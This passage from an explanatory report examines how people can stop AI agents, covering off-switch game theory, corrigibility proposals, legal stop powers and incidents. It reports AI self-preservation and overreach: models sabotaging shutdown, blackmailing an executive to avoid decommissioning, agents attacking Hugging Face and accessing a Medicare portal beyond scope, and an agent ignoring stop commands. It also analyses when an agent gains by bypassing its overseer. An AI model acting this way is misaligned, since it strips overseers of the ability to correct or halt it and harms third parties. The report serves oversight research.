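Yan's automated-review group tests more directly whether people decide better when a system asks them less often. Participants in this group answered 10 requests instead of 18, including all seven about overreach. They approved 46.1% of the overreach requests, compared with 40.3% under per-action approval, so fewer requests did not visibly make people more careful. However, 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, and the benefit of asking less often might appear only in longer sessions, like those in which Anthropic's testers became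 less likely to refuse dangerous commands.

Teams should be particularly careful about relaxing approval for reliable agents, because a clean record is little evidence of how an agent will handle kinds of work it hasn't done. If the record consists of human approvals, it may show only that people had stopped reading the requests. The storage team would have better grounds for relaxing a rule if it checked a random sample of past deletions and found that nobody missed the files. Even then, it should keep the rule about emptying the bin, because the agent's good record with reversible deletions depends partly on people being able to restore files it deleted by mistake.

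## Can people stop a system between decision points?

Even with good rules and well-placed questions, the storage agent works for long stretches without asking anyone anything. If it starts deleting the wrong files during one of them, someone has to interrupt it. Continuous control also relies on interruption as a last protection. A single approved command can run for an hour or delete 4,000 files, and a person who approved the wrong one can limit the damage only by stopping it partway.

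### What a successful stop requires

Interrupting a system prevents harm only if someone notices the problem, decides to stop the system and gives a command that takes effect, and the system then stops in a safe state. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous technology, describes cases in which one of these steps failed even though people had a way to stop the technology.

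People can receive a warning and still not recognize the danger. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, alarms reached the control room, but the operators attributed them to a familiar condensation problem. A toxic release killed four workers.

People can also notice a danger and fail to act. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then reminded the public what the buttons were for. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. Training alone does not solve the problem. Pilots must break off an unstable landing approach, but they do so only about 3% of the time.

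Successfully stopping a system can also make things worse. In July 2013, a fire broke out in the locomotive of an oil train parked above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Firefighters followed railway instructions and shut down the engine, which had been supplying air to the brakes. The brakes lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and the explosions killed 47 people.

An interruption succeeds only if all four requirements are met. If each is met nine times in ten, independently of the others, the interruption succeeds only about 66% of the time. Delays also add up. If the storage agent deletes two files a second, and its supervisor takes 30 seconds to notice, 20 to decide and 10 to get the command through, the agent will have deleted 120 files by the time it stops.

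### The off-switch game

AI theorists have mostly studied whether a stop command takes effect. After such a command, only momentum keeps a train moving, but a capable agent could anticipate the command and act against it. Russell's phrase "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" illustrates why the agent would not need a survival instinct to do this. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent keeps running.

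In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when an agent would leave its off switch enabled. Suppose the storage agent is considering a clean-up that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the team and a 40% chance of being worth −20. The agent's goal is to do whatever is best for the team. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to let it proceed or switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats this as a game of incomplete information, in which chance sets the action's value and only the human knows it.

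The agent's choices have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Deferring to a perfect judge: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

A perfect judge uses the switch only when the action is bad, so the agent gains by keeping the switch in working order.

Suppose the judge stops only 13.6% of bad actions, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, and never stops a good one. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.864 × (−20), or about −0.9. This is better than acting at once but worse than doing nothing. The agent would have a reason to propose this action only if the judge stopped more than a quarter of bad actions.

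A stricter judge mistakenly refuses some harmless requests. With the clearest display, the volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues refused 75.8% of harmful requests but also 14.2% of harmless ones. The table gives the value of each choice as the agent becomes more confident, with switching off always worth 0.

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to the lax judge | Defer to the strict judge |
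|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | −0.9 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.6 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 8.4 |

Once the agent is more than about 91% sure that its action is good, it does better by bypassing the strict judge, because it loses more from blocked good actions than it gains from blocked bad ones. A person who misses dangers can make an agent prefer to switch itself off, but only mistaken stops give it a reason to bypass the person.

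Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the agent's incentive to defer as

Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where *U* is the action's value to the person and π(*U*) is the probability that the person lets such an action go ahead. They prove that Δ is never negative if the person always judges correctly, and that it is positive if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's decision then works like free information, which can't make a well-informed choice worse. If the agent is already certain that the action is good, the information is worth nothing to it, and even a small chance of a mistaken stop makes Δ negative.

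The agent must also believe that a person's use of the switch carries information about whether it should act. If it believed the person pressed the switch at random, it would have no reason to wait for them, because deferring would give a mixture of acting and switching off, which on average is never better than the better of the two.

For an agent whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive has a simple form:

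Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π′ measures how sharply the person's approval rises with the action's value, and a correction is a decision that overrules the agent's best guess. The incentive grows with the agent's uncertainty and the person's discernment. It shrinks as the agent's estimate of the action's value moves away from zero in either direction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has a good estimate of what it should do and the toddler does not.

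"The Off-Switch Game" models human error with the formula π(*U*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone person. With β = 10, the person lets the good clean-up go ahead 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and deferring is worth about 3.4. But this formula makes serious mistakes rarer than trivial ones, and real inattention can be much worse than it allows. Whatever the value of β, a bad action never has more than a 50% chance of approval, whereas Anthropic's testers approved 86% of plainly dangerous commands.

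An overconfident agent is hard to correct. A designer could strengthen the incentive by making the agent less certain than its evidence justifies, but an underconfident agent gets little done. In simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

The game covers a single decision, and the agent can learn about the objective only from the person's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn more and then decide. The theorem also assumes that the agent wants what the person wants, and developers would still have to train such an agent.

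### Other ways to make agents accept a stop

Even an agent that never reasons about its off switch can learn to avoid interruption. Suppose that cleaning a client folder leads to a reward of 10, but a supervisor interrupts half the time and an interrupted run gets no reward. Compressing old videos leads to a reward of 7, and nobody interrupts it. An agent that learns from its average reward will value cleaning the folder at 5, so it will compress videos instead and avoid the supervisor.

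Orseau and Armstrong (2016) showed that some learning algorithms avoid this. An off-policy learner estimates what the best continuation would have earned, even if something else happened. It therefore still values the client folder at 10. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' summary of the result, such a learner can find the best policy for its reward as if nobody had interrupted it, provided there are limits on how often people do so.

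The guarantee has a drawback, because an agent whose learning ignores interruptions can't use them to learn what its supervisor wants. If the supervisor stepped in because the client folder was off limits, the agent will go back to it. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the agent treats the interruption as evidence about what the person wants. The guarantee also depends on the algorithm. Under the simple training rule described earlier, for example, an agent can learn to avoid interruptions that reduce its reward. Even if a method removes this learned habit, a capable agent may still work out that being stopped would keep it from finishing its task.

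Soares and colleagues (2015) called an agent corrigible if it lets people switch it off, and tried to get this behaviour by adjusting the agent's objective. Suppose the storage agent expects a reward of 10 for finishing. If the designer also gives it 10 when someone stops it, it has no reason to prevent the stop, but no reason to protect the switch either. If deleting the program that relays the stop command would free disk space and earn a reward of 0.01, an otherwise indifferent agent will delete it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that this approach can at best make an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

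The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems that explain why it is so hard to ensure that people can shut a system down. According to Perez, the theorems show that agents meeting seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Some qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience and careful discrimination between options, can strengthen this tendency.

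Thornley's proposed solution is to train agents to have incomplete preferences. Such an agent would prefer some outcomes to others when it runs for the same length of time in both, but would have no preference between running for an hour and running for a day. This differs from indifference, because the offer of a penny would be enough to make an indifferent agent prefer to keep running. A penny would not give Thornley's agent a preference, just as an extra pound a year does not settle the choice for someone torn between two careers. The agent would therefore have no reason to give anything up to run longer.

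One difficulty is that real actions change both the chance of a shutdown and the quality of the work, so the agent also needs a rule for choosing between gambles. Another is getting training to produce these preferences, since an agent could act as if it had them in every training situation and still follow a different rule elsewhere, as the CoinRun agent did.

A large penalty for evading shutdown doesn't rule evasion out. If the penalty is 1,000,000, an agent will still take an action that earns 10 and has a 1 in 200,000 chance of evading shutdown, because the expected penalty is only 5. Benavoli and colleagues, whose work Perez discusses, prove that no ordinary scale of utility can strictly forbid evasion, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. They would instead give the stop command absolute priority over every other objective. An agent built that way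 might spend all its effort on making disobedience slightly less likely and never start the task. Their solution also works only if the surrounding infrastructure can bring the system to a safe state.

Vincent Conitzer reverses the problem by making a system's main goal to be switched off. While the system is too weak to switch itself off, it does useful work as a secondary goal. Once it is strong enough to defeat its containment, it shuts itself down. Perez points out that the scheme's safety depends on developers responding to the shutdown by no longer building stronger systems.

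### Do language models resist being stopped?

None of these proposals describes how developers build today's language models, so experiments are a better guide to how those models behave. In a large set of trials that Perez summarises, Schlatter and colleagues found that some frontier models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Some did so in nearly every run, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

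Researchers disagree about how to explain this behaviour. The model may have a drive to keep running, either for its own sake or because it must keep running to finish the task. The behaviour could also result from conflicting instructions, since a model told to complete a task and allow a shutdown cannot always do both. On that view, the model has prioritised the wrong instruction and may have no drive to keep running.

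When the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that rank above the user's, most models became more likely to resist. This counts against the simplest version of the conflict explanation, because a model that followed the higher-ranking instruction should have resisted less. But it does not show that the models have a drive to survive, because they still had an unfinished task, and training may have rewarded them for overcoming obstacles.

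Two variations would help separate the explanations. If resistance disappears when the instructions clearly give shutdown priority over the task, ambiguity was probably the cause. If a model still resists when it has no task left, a conflict can hardly be the cause. The cause makes no immediate difference to the person trying to stop an agent, but it determines the remedy, because clearer instructions could resolve a conflict but would do little against a drive.

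Anthropic's experiments on agentic misalignment put leading models in a harsher situation, a simulated company where they learned that an executive planned to decommission them. The models blackmailed him in 79% to 96% of runs. In a variant that Anthropic's researchers called "extremely contrived", most were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved his life.

Resistance seems less common in ordinary situations. In a test using realistic, harmless scenarios, Chen and colleagues found misaligned behaviour in 15.8% of the cases designed around resisting shutdown, compared with 26.0% of those about saving effort. Perez concludes that the experiments show that resistance is possible but not that it is common. The dilemmas are stylised, the models often suspect they are being tested, and nobody has measured how often resistance happens in normal use.

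A more ordinary danger is that an agent drifts out of bounds through a series of sensible-looking steps. In one study of such drift, a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. That is useful warning if each step takes a minute, but if each step takes a second, only software could respond in time.

Agents can also stop too easily. In a documented case, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. It complied, deleting its files and transferring its administrative privileges to him. Systems therefore need to authenticate stop commands so that strangers can't use them to take control.

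Perez distinguishes a model from the program that runs it. A model can only produce a request to send an email, and the program that holds the email account sends it. Even if a model's output strongly resists a shutdown, someone who controls the program can still withdraw its password, close the account or cut the connection. People should therefore put the stop in conventional software that the agent can't change, rather than rely on the model to obey.

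### Three incidents and the time it took to notice

The inbox agent of February 2026, described earlier, illustrates this distinction. Its user, a safety researcher according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, noticed the deletions and told it to stop. Those commands failed because they depended on the agent's cooperation. Saito and colleagues report that the deletions finally ended when the process was terminated, which did not require the agent to cooperate. Terminating the process could not restore what the agent had already deleted.

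OpenAI could have shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it did not know that it needed to. During an internal test of OpenAI's models, about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another began to coordinate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. It could defend its own systems but could not shut down the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

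OpenAI took even longer to learn that on 18 June its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. The company found out in August, at least 44 days later.

A better off switch would not have shortened either delay. More decision points would not necessarily have helped either, because an agent that oversteps its authorised scope may not stop to ask. To notice such behaviour in time, an operator needs records of what its agents do outside their assigned environment, and a person or program to check those records while the agents are running. Outsiders also need a way to find out whose agent has entered their systems. Hugging Face might have shortened the delay by phoning the operator if it had known who that was.

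### Who may order a stop?

If an agent's operator has not noticed a problem or does not want to stop the agent, someone else may have to order a stop. Perez asks of any such arrangement what can technically be stopped, who has the authority, what evidence justifies the order, and whose knowledge counts.

An agent is technically harder to stop than an escalator because different companies may control the agent's parts. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene.

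| Place | What a halt there stops | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Access to a particular service | Attempts through other services |
| The server running the agent's program | That copy of the program | A copy restarted elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Answers to new requests | The program and any actions under way |
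| The computer chips | Work on those chips | Effects in other systems |
| The power supply | Everything running on that equipment | Effects in other systems, and perhaps damaged logs |

Stopping an agent in any of these ways does not recall a message it has sent or restore a record it has deleted. If the storage agent has asked the cloud provider to erase an archive overnight, the team must cancel that request as well as stop the agent. A stop procedure therefore needs a list of pending actions and an order for dealing with them.

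To find out how often anything stops a harmful system, Perez had two language models from rival laboratories independently classify 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. After screening, 1,213 cases remained. In 972 of them, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was occurring. A technical cut-off inside the system stopped it in only 32 of the other 241 cases. Companies, infrastructure providers, courts and government agencies stopped it in the rest.

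In 632 of the unstopped cases, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had provided for it. Perez found that legal authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. But for agentic systems, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. New legal powers alone would therefore do little where people lack the technical means to stop an agent.

The database collects harms, so these figures probably omit many cases in which someone stopped a system quietly and in time. The two models agreed in only about 60% of cases on whether a stop had been feasible, and Perez resolved the disagreements. The large number of missing legal powers partly reflects a decision to classify deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. Only two cases involved a system resisting a stop, and in one of them a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer.

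Aviation offers an example of a complete stopping process. In March 2019, after two fatal crashes, regulators in China, Europe and the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of one another. The American order took effect at once but let aircraft already in the air complete their flights. It set no return date, and the American regulator lifted the ban only in November 2020, when a separate directive specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again.

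In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. After training a filter against the weakness that had prompted the order, it restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. The government used an export-control measure because no American law specific to AI gives an authority the power to halt a running system.

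Courts can order a stop too, but usually after the harm has happened and only if someone brings a case. They can also cancel a stop. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, an American court blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling because the government had treated every rig as equally dangerous. The government then replaced the ban with another that had the same effect. An authority trying to halt a whole class of AI agents could face the same objection if only one of them has caused harm.

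Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. Only three of these, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, cover stopping a system while it is running. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state", but doesn't define that state. Organisations using such a system must suspend it if they find reason to suspect a risk, but the Act gives no public authority the power to use the stop procedure.

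Perez proposes requiring companies to maintain a way to stop the system at each place they control, and giving an agency emergency power to order its use. The orders would expire quickly unless renewed and would state the conditions for resuming. This would connect legal authority to technical control, but the agency would still need evidence of danger, and the companies it supervises hold most of that evidence.

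Another approach doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem and ordering a stop. Some researchers have proposed chips that work only while someone periodically renews their authorisation. An 1898 railway rule book used a similar principle. A driver who ran over a warning detonator and then received no further signal had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

The storage team could apply this principle by giving its agent a login that expires every 15 minutes. An unnoticed fault would then last at most 15 minutes, if the person renewing the login checks the work first. But an eight-hour day would require 32 renewals, enough that people could start renewing by habit without checking. Like a step budget, the login could also expire before the agent has verified the copy of a recording it has removed. To make stopping then safe, the team would need separate software that keeps every original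 until its copy is verified.
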